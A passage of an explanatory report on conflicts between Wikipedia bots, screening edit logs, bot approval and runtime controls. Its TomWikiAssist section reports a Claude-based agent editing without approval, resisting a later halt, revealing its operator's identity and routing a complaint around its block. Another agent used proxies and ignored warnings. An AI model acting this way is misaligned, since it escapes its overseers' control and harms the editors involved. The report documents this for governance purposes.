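The low figure comes mostly from the last step, which removes nine in ten of the reverts that passed the filter, including 16,499 to interwiki links and 10,388 to double redirects. Removing the redirect reverts seems safe, because the bots were applying the same simple rule and often the same code. Removing the interwiki reverts is more doubtful, because two bots could disagree about which French article matched an English one while their edit summaries still described ordinary link upkeep. The sample checks were designed to test whether a pattern had picked out the right kind of task, not whether two bots disagreed over it.

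The checks would probably have revealed any large group of hidden conflicts. Samples of that size should have included at least about 270 of the 27,635 reverts removed in the last step, and the researchers did find more conflicts by reading sampled edits. But they published no error rate, so the number of smaller groups they missed is unknown.

The paper's own figures show that the filter also misses real conflicts. The conflicts that Geiger and Halfaker identified on English Wikipedia made up 1.39 percent of bot-bot reverts in its articles, or about 3,400. The filter caught only 1,722 of these, probably because some conflicts touch each page only once. In one case, an approved bot malfunctioned and added an unnecessary tag to many pages, and another bot removed it from each. Including the missing reverts raises the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.8 percent. That is still small, but anyone who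 reuses the filter should know that it missed about half of the conflict reverts already identified.

The estimate is also much better supported for English than for other languages. English Wikipedia accounted for 44 percent of the reverts in articles but more than 99 percent of the identified conflicts that passed the filter. Both researchers work mainly in English and say that other editions probably contain conflicts they missed.

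### Judging the dispute

Halfaker had made the main objection before the replication appeared. An early criticism is in Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer (2017), in *Wikipedia bots fight*, a research column in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, *The Signpost*. In his part of the column, Halfaker argued that the first study had assumed its reverts were conflicts without looking at any. His example was a redirect that RussBot and Addbot had updated two years apart, each after an editor renamed the article it led to. As with Xqbot and DarknessBot, this looked like one bot reverting the other. (The column also contains a slip. It has bots fighting more on German than on Portuguese Wikipedia, which reverses the study's finding.)

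The evidence favours Geiger and Halfaker's view that most of the reverts do not show bots in conflict. They read individual cases, which Tsvetkova and colleagues did not, and it is hard to call half a million reverts a conflict when no bot ever answered them. Tsvetkova and colleagues did establish that bots regularly undo one another's edits, and that this happens slowly and can go on for years. An operator who looks for such reverts for the first time will probably find some.

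The 0.5 percent figure is less certain than the general conclusion because it relies on edit summaries and covers different years from the first team's study. Bot-bot reverts in English articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, when bots removed interwiki links that had become redundant. That year accounts for 41 percent of the English total and falls after the first team's data end. Adding harmless reverts lowers the proportion that are conflicts without making conflicts rarer. Geiger and Halfaker do not give a separate estimate for the decade that the first team studied.

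A share of reverts is also a poor guide to the number of loops, because fast loops produce many more reverts than slow ones. CyberBot II and AnomieBOT made 396 reverts in a single episode, 13 percent of the 3,007. The loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot lasted more than two years and included only 41 reverts. An operator who wants to know how often two agents' mandates clash should count each loop once.

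Geiger and Halfaker also report that Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every real conflict the two researchers examined. This supports their view that the community governs its bots well, though the examples come mostly from the Wikipedia edition they knew best. Both had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, and Halfaker still did, which gave them expert knowledge but also some stake in the answer. They disclosed these ties and published their code and data for others to check.

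The first team initially stood by its interpretation. In a June 2017 interview, *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), the interviewer mentioned that Wikipedia considered the problem minor. Taha Yasseri, who co-wrote the study, had just called the "rather antagonistic interactions" surprising among bots that shared a goal, and he did not respond to the point. Luciano Floridi, another co-author, concluded that even good mechanisms may turn out badly without rules that promote collaboration. However, Wikipedia's bots did have such rules, and the study had described the bots as "gated and monitored".

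Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues came closest to a concession seven years later, in *Human-machine social systems* (2024), a review of research on mixed groups of people and machines. They wrote that back-and-forth reverts between bots "rarely indicate direct opinion conflict". Citing Geiger and Halfaker, they described the reverts as routine maintenance or a reflection of conflicts between the bots' owners, which is close to the replication's conclusion.

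The older account still circulates. Yasseri (2024), in the handbook chapter *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, again describes bots reverting each other for years without anyone noticing, and does not cite the replication. He also presents the sevenfold gap between Portuguese and German bots as a real difference, without the 2017 study's correction for edit volume. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (October 2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, still use Wikipedia's bots as an example of persistent conflict between software agents. Such conflicts do happen, as with Mathbot and FrescoBot, but it is a mistake to treat them as typical of the reverts in the original data.

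### A later study of four bots

Newcomb and Mangane also agree with the replication. They examined edits that four busy bots made to English Wikipedia in the first three weeks of January 2019, and found some malfunctions but no conflict between bots.

Their evidence is useful mainly for explaining apparent conflicts. They read small samples, often of 10 or 20 edits, and counted a revert only if it came within 24 hours of the original edit. The typical gap between bots' reverts is a month, so this window would exclude many of the reverts they were looking for. In the loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot, it would have included Mathbot's prompt restorations but excluded all of FrescoBot's edits, making the exchange look one-sided.

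### Conflicts that leave no matching revert

Both 2017 studies count a revert only when a page returns to exactly the same text. Suppose two bots keep changing a population figure between 4,000 and 4,200, and between each of their edits somebody adds a sentence elsewhere in the article. The page never has the same text twice, so comparing hashes of the whole page detects no reverts. Loops are therefore easiest to miss on the busiest pages. Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge that a search for partial reverts might find further cases and different proportions.

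These measures can also be misleading for loops among three agents. In the earlier example, A changes an item from 0 to 1, B changes it from 1 to 2, and C changes it back to 0. C's edit undoes both A's and B's, but a program has to count just one of them as reverted. Tsvetkova's team chose the first edit after the restored version, which is A's. Geiger and Halfaker describe choosing the last edit before the revert, which is B's. Either way, the reverts between any two agents all go in one direction. Each pair therefore has an imbalance of 1 and a reciprocity of 0, the same as a pair in which one agent never responds to being reverted, even though the loop never ends.

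Edit summaries are least reliable when an agent malfunctions, as CyberBot II did. Geiger and Halfaker used the bots' names as well as their summaries to label that conflict and others they knew of. If a less familiar bot had the same fault, a pattern that matched only the summary could easily misclassify its edits as maintenance.

Both studies also concentrate on articles, although 39 percent of the bot-bot reverts that Geiger and Halfaker collected were on other pages. The two researchers had heard of disputes over bots on file and category pages that might include bot-bot conflict, but left these for later research. Searching for reverts between bots also won't find disputes among people about a bot, such as the one over HagermanBot.

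### Screening a fleet's logs

The strengths and blind spots of these studies suggest a procedure for someone who runs a fleet.

1. Log every change with the item, the agent, its task, the time, what prompted the change, and the values before and after. Compute a hash for each field or section as well as for the whole item, so that an unrelated edit can't hide a revert.

2. Find every return to an earlier value, and list all the agents whose changes it undid. Treat each agent separately even if they all belong to one operator. Tsvetkova's team merged bots with the same owner, which made sense for Wikipedia, but in a company's own fleet it would erase every conflict.

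3. Flag any item that returns to an earlier value more than once, whichever agents are involved. The logs should cover at least twice the interval at which the slowest agent runs, which is long enough for a two-agent loop to produce about four reverts. If an agent runs every two months, that means four months of logs. Any limit on the age of the undone change should also depend on the agents' schedules, because a limit of 180 days would hide a loop with an agent that runs once a year.

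4. Separately, add up the reverts between each pair of agents across all items. Look for an agent that has suddenly begun to undo another's recent work in many places, even if only once in each. This is how to catch the conflicts that Geiger and Halfaker's filter missed.

5. Read some of the cases, including the fastest, the longest-lasting and a random selection of the rest. Find out what prompted the changes, and ask whether the agents would continue if people left everything else alone. If it is possible to run the agents on a copy, give each one the other's output and see whether it changes it.

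6. When a type of revert proves to be routine, write a rule that dismisses it in bulk. Base the rule on what changed rather than on the agent's description of the change. Then check a random sample of the dismissed reverts that would otherwise have raised a flag. If a sample of *n* contains no conflicts, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A clean sample of 100 therefore leaves room for 3 percent, and one of 300 for 1 percent.

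7. Read the complaints that people have made about the agents, since some conflicts leave no reverts.

8. Report the number of separate loops, the items affected and how long each loop lasted, along with the number of reverts. Give a range if the total depends on how many cases the rules in step 6 dismissed.

On Wikipedia, step 3 would have flagged the loop between CyberBot II and AnomieBOT in about five hours, at the pace of edits on the worst-affected article. It would have flagged the loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot after about six weeks, when FrescoBot shortened the same link a second time.

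### False alarms to expect

Such a search will mostly find agents doing their jobs. These are the patterns most likely to resemble a conflict.

| What the log shows | What is usually happening | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents switch a link back and forth, months apart | People keep renaming the page it leads to | The history of that page |
| One agent adds a notice and another removes it | The notice describes a temporary condition | When the condition began and ended |
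| One agent adds entries to a list and another deletes them | The list is a queue, and people have dealt with the entries | Whether somebody handled each request |
| One agent undoes another's old work on thousands of items, once each | A migration, or a new decision that replaces an old one | The approval for the new task |
| An agent keeps undoing its own changes | It is refreshing a list, a tally or a test page | Whether the source data changed |
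| A person undoes an agent's change along with someone else's | The person objected to the other edit | Which change came first, and why it went |

Reverts from routine queue work can far outnumber real conflicts in an edit log. On the page where Wikipedia's editors and bots report vandals to administrators, some bots add reports and others remove them once an administrator has acted. Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 bot-bot reverts on that page, about 18 times the number of likely conflicts they found in all the articles of seven Wikipedia editions. An operator should identify the queues in a fleet before screening anything else.

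Timing often identifies reverts that only remove temporary notices. When an administrator protects a page from editing, one bot adds a notice, and another removes it when the protection ends. These reverts cluster at 7 and 30 days, the two most common periods of protection. But two scheduled agents stuck in a loop can revert each other just as regularly, so a regular interval is a reason to look up the cause but not enough to dismiss the case.

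Reverts by people need to be interpreted with the same care. Newcomb and Mangane found that 93 percent of the time that people reverted AnomieBOT's edits to articles, they also undid a person's edit. Typically, someone had added poor material, the bot had tidied its references or dated a tag, and another editor then removed both edits. Counting these reverts as objections to AnomieBOT would have made a reliable bot look troublesome.

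Some false alarms still point to a real problem elsewhere. Bots tag an article as an "orphan" when no other page links to it, and remove the tag when one does. If the tag is repeatedly added and removed, the bots are working correctly, but two people may be fighting over the only link. RonBot's reverts pointed to a fault in the bot itself, which had been adding footballers to a category for players with no declared position, although most of the articles already gave one. On its busiest day, 7 January 2019, other edits undid 87 percent of its work. No other bot had a conflicting task, so a screen limited to disputes between bots would have missed the fault.

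## Approving an agent before it runs

A search of the logs finds a conflict only after two agents have started undoing each other's work. English Wikipedia also tries to prevent trouble earlier by requiring operators to get approval for each task before a bot carries it out. Its bot policy (May 2024 version) gives three reasons: bots can edit far faster than people, each edit gets less scrutiny, and bots can cause severe disruption if they malfunction or someone misuses them.

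The Bot Approvals Group makes the decisions. Its members are volunteers who have written and run bots. Anyone who wants to join posts a statement, advertises it on four Wikipedia discussion pages and waits seven days while other editors comment. A bureaucrat, a volunteer who can grant certain user rights, then decides whether to admit the applicant. The group can approve a task, refuse it, attach conditions or withdraw its approval later. It has no authority over operators, so a complaint about an operator's conduct goes through Wikipedia's ordinary process for disputes between editors.

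### From application to bot flag

An operator begins by creating a separate account for the bot and linking it to their own. The policy expects operators to be editors in good standing with experience in the kind of work the bot will do. If other editors can give the bot orders, it must verify who they are and publicly name the editor who ordered each edit.

The operator then files a public request for approval that describes exactly what the bot will do, whether it will run automatically or under supervision, and when and how fast it will edit. The operator must also show that editors want the task done, usually by linking to a discussion where they agreed to it. Agreement among a few people on a quiet talk page may not be enough. According to the policy, such agreements have often caused controversy once more editors heard about them, so reviewers often ask operators to post a notice where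 the affected editors will see it.

Any editor can ask questions or object. If the task looks acceptable, a member of the group usually authorises a short trial and sets its terms. The operator supervises the bot, reviews its edits and repairs any mistakes, and the bot has to run slowly enough for others to check its work. If problems appear, the group may order a longer trial. Without permission, operators can test only in their own user pages or with a very small number of edits to test pages such as Wikipedia's sandbox.

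After the trial, the group approves or refuses the task, unless the operator withdraws the request or lets it lapse. Wikipedia archives the whole discussion, so anyone can later look up what the bot had permission to do. A bureaucrat then gives a newly approved bot its flag. After that, the default list of recent changes leaves out the bot's edits, so the trial is other editors' best chance to see what it does.

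### Two requests from 2024

A good request makes clear what the bot must leave alone. *Bot requests/Archive 86* records an example from a page where editors suggest work for bots. On 2 February 2024, an unregistered editor asked for a change to Linktext, a template that links the parts of a foreign-language phrase to their dictionary entries, but only where every part was a single Korean syllable or a digit. The editor listed cases outside the task, including a Chinese phrase and a Korean one in which the two syllables of the word for "village" formed one part. The editor also named an article in which a space between two templates had to stay.

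Primefac, who operates PrimeBOT and also reviews requests for the approvals group, replied about 12 hours later that the search pattern would have to be slightly more complex than the editor had suggested. Primefac planned some small-scale tests, then filed a request for approval at 21:34 that day. The request was probably for PrimeBOT's 43rd task, which the group approved on 4 February. The policy allows approval without a formal trial when a task is simple and uncontroversial, especially if the group trusts the operator. The list of exceptions would have helped with or without a trial, because a reviewer could run the pattern on each one and see whether the bot left it unchanged.

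The request in *Bots/Requests for approval/Arjunaraocbot* (2024) was much less specific. The bot's operator asked permission to make "maintenance edits", such as adding or removing categories and templates, whenever required. The operator did not identify the categories or give a rule for choosing between adding and removing, and left the space for links to relevant discussions empty. The operator filed the request at 04:09 on 23 March 2024, and the group refused it at 07:35.

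Nobody could have tested that request for conflicts, because it did not define what the bot would do to any particular page.

### How long a decision takes

Waiting times vary widely. In late April 2024, three of the current applications listed on *Bots/Requests for approval* had been open for more than 11 months. The table compares these with three requests that the group decided quickly.

| Request | Filed | Outcome | Time taken |
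|---|---|---|---|
| Arjunaraocbot | 23 March 2024 | Refused the same day | Under 3.5 hours |
| PrimeBOT, probably task 43 | 2 February 2024 | Approved 4 February | About two days |
| ButlerBlogBot, apparently task 4 | 25 April 2024 | Approved 3 May | About eight days |
| PrimeBOT, task 39 | 11 May 2023 | On hold in late April 2024 | More than 11 months |
| AussieBot, task 1 | 22 March 2023 | In an extended trial in late April 2024 | 13 months |
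| DoggoBot, task 10 | 2 March 2023 | In trial in late April 2024 | Nearly 14 months |

Six requests are too few to establish a typical wait or a refusal rate, but they show that approval can be quick when the task is clear. The reviewers did not cause all of the delay. AussieBot's entry had a note that the group needed a response from the user, and even an experienced reviewer's own bot had a task on hold for most of a year.

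### Approval belongs to the task

Approval covers a particular task, so a bot approved for one job usually needs a new request before it starts another. The policy quotes an editor called Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence. Someone who drives without a licence can get into trouble however well they drive, and a licence doesn't entitle anyone to speed.

Operators can fix bugs and make small adjustments without seeking new approval. For example, if a bot has approval to archive old discussions for one group of editors, its operator can change how old a discussion must be before the bot archives it. The operator would probably need to file a new request to extend the work to another group's page, though the approvals group might grant it quickly. A bot with approval to remove deleted categories from articles would need further approval to remove deleted files.

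The distinction between an adjustment and a new task matters because a small adjustment can start a loop. An operator might reasonably consider switching from the long form of a link to the short one a minor adjustment, but that was the only difference between Mathbot and FrescoBot.

Approval on English Wikipedia doesn't automatically extend to other editions. According to *Steward requests/Bot status*, KiranBOT's 12th task was already approved on English Wikipedia when its operator applied to run it across many wikis. These applications stay open for at least two weeks so that editors elsewhere can comment.

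The approvals group can decide quickly, without a trial, on simple tasks and on duplicates of existing ones. Duplication is usually harmless if the bots follow the same rule, as Xqbot and DarknessBot did when they repaired redirects. But two tasks with the same purpose can still conflict over details, as in the example of the image bots with different standards for a copyright rationale. A duplicate's mandate overlaps with the existing bot's by definition, so a reviewer should compare what the two bots do before granting fast approval.

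### Stricter rules for riskier tasks

Some bots have administrator rights, which let them do things that ordinary editors can't, such as deleting pages or blocking accounts. Only an administrator may operate such a bot. Editors first decide in a prominent forum whether they want the task done, and the approvals group then assesses the program. Operators of other bots can keep their code private, but the operator of an administrator bot must show the code to any administrator or member of the approvals group who asks.

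These bots also have different trials. Where practical, the operator runs the bot without administrator rights, so it can't carry out its most powerful actions. Otherwise, the operator runs it from their own account and clearly marks its edits. The operator has to watch the bot closely, including after code updates, and shut it down at the first sign of a fault. If the operator loses administrator rights, the bot normally loses them at the same time.

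Unsupervised bots generally may not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling. The policy allows an exception if editors agree to the task and one of two conditions is met. Either the operator shows that there will be no mistakes, for example by preparing a complete list of changes for a single run, or editors accept a certain rate of mistakes because the work is valuable enough, as they have with some bots that revert vandalism.

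The policy also discourages cosmetic changes, which alter a page's underlying text without affecting what readers see or helping editors run the site. A bot may usually make such a change only as part of a more substantial edit, unless the group has approved an exception. The rule is mainly meant to keep trivial edits out of page histories, but it can also prevent loops. FrescoBot's shortening of Mathbot's links made no difference to readers, so it would ordinarily count as cosmetic. Under the policy, undoing a cosmetic edit is also cosmetic, and an editor who objects to one should usually contact the bot's operator instead of undoing it.

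On Wikipedia, large-scale creation of articles and other pages meant for readers always needs approval. Editors never set a number for "large-scale", but nobody opposed a suggestion that it mean anything above 25 or 50 pages.

### What reviewers and trials miss

A trial can reveal mistakes that a bot makes often, but is much weaker evidence about rare ones. The policy doesn't fix a size for trials. Suppose reviewers find no mistakes in a trial of 50 randomly chosen edits. By the same rule of thumb as for samples of logs, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/50, or 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the bot then made 20,000 edits, as many as 1,200 could be wrong.

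Conflicts with other bots are even easier to miss. Suppose FrescoBot had been due to correct links on 100,000 pages, including all 54 lists that Mathbot maintained. A trial on 50 randomly chosen pages would have had less than a 3 percent chance of including any of Mathbot's lists. Even if it had included one, FrescoBot's edit would have looked correct at the time. Mathbot restored the longer links at its next daily update, so a reviewer would have had to check the page again the following day to see the conflict.

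A reviewer could find such a conflict more easily by reading the requests, but the policy doesn't specifically require operators to list other bots that change the same material, so the reviewer has to know about those bots already or think to look for them. Checking a new task against a fleet's 100 approved tasks would take 100 comparisons, which is manageable if every approval records which items an agent changes and what form it leaves them in. The reviewer can then check whether either agent in a pair would alter the other's results, though these pairwise checks could still miss loops among three agents.

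Even a thorough review covers only the conditions at the time. RussBot and Cydebot would have passed one at any point before an administrator forgot to remove a redirect tag. On English Wikipedia, approval lapses for inactivity only when both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years. Editors can ask the Bot Approvals Group to re-examine any approval, but someone has to notice a reason to ask.

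Who takes part in a review also affects what it finds. In his chapter for the Institute of Network Cultures, Geiger describes how HagermanBot got permission to sign other people's comments. Tawker, the group member who also ran AntiVandalBot, asked for a demonstration, asked the operator one technical question, and approved the bot about 24 hours later. No other editor joined the discussion. The review covered how the bot worked, but the later objections were about whether it should sign every comment immediately.

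Geiger explains the difference with an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A neighbourhood can control speeding with police officers or speed bumps. An officer can wave an ambulance through, but a speed bump slows every vehicle. Similarly, a custom that people enforce only occasionally can become a different and less welcome rule when a bot applies it every time. A reviewer therefore learns more by asking whether people would accept a custom if a program enforced it without exception than by asking only whether the custom exists.

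HagermanBot shows why technical reviewers shouldn't be the only people to consider a task that affects many others. It is a single case, though, so we can't tell from it how often quick approvals cause disputes.

### TomWikiAssist

Approval can only work as intended if operators ask for it. The operator of TomWikiAssist, a Claude-based agent that edited English Wikipedia in March 2026, did not ask for approval.

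According to The Wikipedian, the agent began editing in the first week of the month, though the agent later wrote that it had been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it. Its new articles included "Constitutional AI", "Scalable Oversight" and "Long Bets", which is about a scheme for public wagers on the future. The Wikipedian judged "Long Bets" a competent summary that could have passed a casual review, but volunteers who check new articles flagged the agent's writing on 6 March.

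The agent soon disclosed on its user page that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its own sources. But Wikipedia's policy makes a bot's operator responsible for its edits, so the disclosure did not settle who would answer for them. An editor's first attempt to halt the agent worked, but a later one did not. An administrator blocked the account for running as an unapproved bot.

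A blocked account can normally still edit its own talk page. Within a week, the administrator used that page to ask what the agent's purpose was and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent answered that the operator had set only a general direction. According to the agent's blog post *The Interrogation* (2026), the operator learned about the edits when the editors did.

The agent also put the editors in an awkward position by volunteering the operator's name. They wanted to know who was responsible, but Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing other users' identities. The usual approval process avoids this problem because operators identify themselves through their own Wikipedia accounts, which makes them answerable for their bots without having to reveal their real names.

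When another editor pressed for more information, the agent posted a section with "Conduct concerns" in its heading. There the agent accused the editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot, and described questions about its operator's identity as an attack on a private person. The block kept it from posting the complaint on the usual noticeboard, so it asked an uninvolved editor to post it there. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page as well.

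On 12 March the agent published its blog post, which portrayed the editors as hostile. It also posted about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) identifies the operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial technology company Covexent. Jacobs later told reporters he had thought important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and the agent could do a decent job of adding them. He called the ban an overreaction. He also said he "might have suggested" the agent write about its experience, so its posts are poor evidence of what it would have done unprompted.

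### Why rules about speed did not catch it

Wikipedia's bot policy requires every bot, however slowly it works, to have permission before it edits, except for limited testing and work in its operator's own user pages. TomWikiAssist had no permission. The policy describes bots as programs that can continue without further human decisions once someone starts them. In its blog post, the agent called itself something between a bot and a person, which Wikipedia's policies weren't written for. That description fits its conversations with editors, but its editing was close to the policy's definition of a bot.

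Enforcing the requirement was harder, because editors first had to notice that a program was running the account. Conventional bots are often recognizable because they make many similar edits in a short time, so the policy's section on "bot-like editing" covers high-speed or large-scale edits, by a person or a program, that go against consensus or contain errors an attentive person would avoid. The section doesn't treat speed alone as disruptive.

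TomWikiAssist edited at roughly a human pace and created several articles, well below the suggested threshold of 25 or 50 for bulk creation. This wasn't editing "at scale" by Wikipedia's usual measures, though the agent described it that way in its blog post. Its speed and volume would not have distinguished it from an enthusiastic new editor, and the volunteers noticed it because of how its articles read.

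That method depends on volunteers recognising the style of the text. They review every new article, so an agent that creates articles is more likely to be caught than one that makes small changes to existing pages. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made LLM-generated edits to a range of articles. It used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections, and ignored warnings. An administrator blocked it too.

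If Jacobs had applied for approval, the group would almost certainly have refused. According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), he had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. That is even less precise than the "maintenance edits" in Arjunaraocbot's request. Writing an article also requires constant judgement about context, and a guideline already barred editors from using LLMs to generate new articles from scratch.

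### The March 2026 rule on LLM text

Editors replaced that guideline on 20 March 2026 with a broader one that prohibits using LLMs "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may use an LLM to refine their own writing, if it adds no content of its own, and to help translate articles from other language editions, under further conditions.

The proposal had overwhelming support, with a vote of 40 to 2 according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* and 44 to 2 according to other accounts. Editors had already been discussing how to protect the site from AI agents since mid-February, before TomWikiAssist made the debate more urgent, in a thread that drew more than 140 comments. Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, still saw scale as a major danger, and told Adair that an agent could run 24 hours a day and cause far more disruption than a person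 using an LLM.

The new guideline makes some decisions easier because editors no longer have to establish whether a person or an agent posted a passage. If an LLM wrote it and neither exception applies, it doesn't belong in the article. But the guideline covers text, so it doesn't replace approval for agents. An LLM agent that only repaired broken links might add no prohibited text, but it would still need permission as a bot.

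Enforcement still depends on detection. Since December 2025, an automatic filter on Wikipedia has looked for edits that may contain LLM-generated text, and in September 2026 English Wikipedia began warning people who paste text with hidden traces of a chatbot. The warning appears in the site's visual editor, so an agent that submits edits directly through Wikipedia's programming interface would not encounter it.

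In June, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said that the site did not trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026). The ban on AI-generated articles was still in force in October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

That month, the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed unapproved edits that it attributed to OpenAI's agents. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation as saying that none were on pages visible to general readers and that almost all involved testing. Wikipedia's policy allows a few test edits without approval, so some of these might have been acceptable if the operator had come forward. Instead, the Foundation had to investigate the edits itself and could say only that it believed OpenAI had run the agents.

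## Limits and stop controls on running agents

Approval and trials can't reveal every conflict, so English Wikipedia also has controls for bots that are already running. Some restrict what a bot does, and others let people stop it. Most work only if the operator has programmed the bot to follow them.

| Control | Compulsory? | What makes it work |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 edits a minute | By custom, unless the bot has approval to go faster | The bot's program |
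| Pausing when the servers fall behind | Optional in the bot policy, but ignoring it can lead to a block | The bot's program and the server |
| Tag that excludes bots from a page | No | The bot's program |
| "In use" tag | No | The bot's program |
| Informative edit summaries | Yes | The operator's wording |
| No purely cosmetic edits | Usually | The bot's program |
| Three-revert rule | Yes | People who notice and report breaches |
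| Stop button | No | The bot's program |
| Block | Yes, once an administrator imposes it | Wikipedia's software |

### Speed limits

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute, or one every three seconds, unless it has explicit approval to go faster. The usual rate in the years Tsvetkova and colleagues studied was slower, at one edit every ten seconds. Operators should run bots more slowly on work that can wait, such as renaming categories. Except on the most urgent tasks, a bot should run slowly enough for people to review its edits.

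A speed limit reduces the damage a faulty bot can do before somebody stops it. If a bot makes 20 edits a minute, a fault that begins at midnight and goes unnoticed until eight in the morning could affect 9,600 pages, and people may have to check every edit.

A bot can do a lot of damage while obeying the edit-rate limit. In August 2008 an editor called Kaldari found that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours, or about eight a minute, which is well within today's limit. Kaldari proposed holding new bots to five edits a minute for their first 1,000 edits, according to *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), an archive of the bot policy's talk page. That cap would still have allowed 600 edits in two hours.

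Another editor, Carl, replied that trials of 50 or 100 edits already dealt with the problem. He later argued that the main reason to limit a bot after its trial was to protect the servers, since editors had tools to undo a faulty bot's edits very quickly. That argument is good when the mistakes are obvious and nobody has built on them, but weaker when other agents have already acted on the faulty edits, because undoing those edits doesn't undo what the other agents did.

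The 20-edit norm depends on operators to follow it, because Wikipedia's software exempts bots from its ordinary limits on editing speed. According to *RFC*, a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' task-tracking site, developers once tried to impose a limit on bots at Wikidata but had to withdraw it after it caused several problems, including breaking a mass-messaging tool.

The Wikimedia Foundation introduced stricter limits on automated requests in 2026, mainly aimed at programs it doesn't know. MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* (2026) lists limits of 500 requests an hour for unidentified programs, 10,000 for logged-in ones, and a "very high" limit for approved bots. The announcement in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), however, exempts approved bots altogether. An unapproved LLM agent that edits at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist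 did, would be unlikely to reach the limits for ordinary accounts.

### Slowing down for busy servers

A fixed limit slows bots even when the servers could handle more edits. Wikimedia's bots can instead adjust to the load. Its sites keep several copies of each database, and heavy editing makes some fall behind the main one. MediaWiki's *Manual:Maxlag parameter* recommends that a bot attach a maximum lag of five seconds to each request. If any copy is further behind than that, the server refuses the request and the bot waits at least five seconds before trying again. People's edits don't carry this condition, so they get priority when the servers are busy.

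When many bots respond to the same signal, they can stop and start together. On Wikidata, where edits reached 1,000 a minute, developers added the delay in its query service to the lag figure that bots respond to. Most bots then stopped whenever that service was about five minutes behind. The service caught up, the bots resumed at full speed, and the service fell behind again. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, this went on for months, and making the threshold five times higher would change only how long each cycle took.

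This happened without any of the bots having to undo another's work. The signal could only stop the bots or let them continue, so they never settled at a speed the service could sustain. Developers proposed slowing the bots gradually as the delay grew, or limiting how many edits the servers would process at once. Ignoring the delay would have caused other problems. Before the developers included it in the signal, the query service sometimes fell half a day behind, and tools that relied on its outdated answers added wrong information to Wikidata.

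The control can also stop careful bots for a long time. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error*, a developer reported on 3 April 2026 that the lag had stayed above six seconds for several days. Bots that used the recommended setting could not get any requests through. An operator could avoid this by choosing a higher setting, but a developer in the Wikidata discussion said that bots that ignored the lag could be blocked.

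### Tags that keep bots off a page

Wikipedia editors can add the *Template:Bots* tag to a page to exclude all bots, exclude only those they name, or admit only those they name. The tag is intended mainly for user pages and their discussion pages, where people may not want automated messages. Under the template's instructions, bots do not have to obey the tag, and whether they do depends on their task, their owners and the terms of their approval. Two common tools for running bots recognise the tag but let the operator override it.

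Exclusion tags could have ended the loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot if editors had added tags naming FrescoBot to the 54 index pages that Mathbot maintained, and if FrescoBot had honoured them. But FrescoBot would then also have stopped correcting genuine link mistakes on those pages. The larger problem is that somebody had to notice the loop first, which took more than two years.

Tags also give some control to anyone who can edit the page. This is useful when a bot keeps damaging an article and its operator is asleep. But a vandal could add the same tag to keep an anti-vandalism bot away, so such a bot should check who added the tag before honouring it.

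Editors use the "in use" tag to ask others to stay away from a page for a short time while they make a major edit. It helps prevent edit conflicts, in which one editor tries to save a page that another has changed in the meantime. Under the bot policy, bots that tidy up after people may honour the tag, and those that do may ignore it if nobody has edited the page for two hours.

Anomie, who operates AnomieBOT, proposed adding the tag to the policy in September 2008. AnomieBOT normally left a page alone for five minutes after its last edit, but waited two hours if the page had the tag. In the same discussion on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, another operator, Rich Farmbrough, reported often finding days-old tags on articles a bot had been avoiding. The time limit prevents a forgotten tag from keeping bots away indefinitely, but it also means the tag can only postpone a loop.

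### The rule on cosmetic edits

The rule against purely cosmetic edits also covers undoing them, so it removes one cause of loops even if nobody notices the conflict. In the earlier model, the rule makes every version that differs only cosmetically a resting state. The loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot would have ended if either bot had followed it. Whichever form was already on the page would have stayed there while the operators agreed on a format.

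The exception that allows cosmetic changes within a more substantial edit could keep such a loop going. Mathbot could have restored its long links whenever it added another mathematician to a list, and FrescoBot could have shortened them again when it repaired a broken link on the same page. To prevent this, each bot would have to leave the existing link format alone even during a permitted edit.

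A program can't identify every cosmetic edit by checking whether the page looks the same, because Wikipedia's bot policy treats some invisible changes as substantive, including those that affect search results or the hidden categories editors use to track work. The rule on cosmetic edits also doesn't help when two bots make conflicting changes that matter to readers, such as when one adds a reference and the other removes it.

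### Revert caps

A revert cap limits how often an editor or agent may undo changes to the same item. The best-known example on Wikipedia is the three-revert rule, which forbids an editor from making more than three reverts on a page within 24 hours. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, undoing part of someone's edit counts as a revert, and reverts count toward the limit even if they undo different material each time. Several reverts count as one if nobody else edits the page between them.

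The limit applies to each person across all their accounts. The bot policy treats a bot as an alternative account of its operator, so two bots with the same operator would presumably share one limit. That would be useful in a fleet, where an operator could otherwise get around a cap by dividing the work among more agents.

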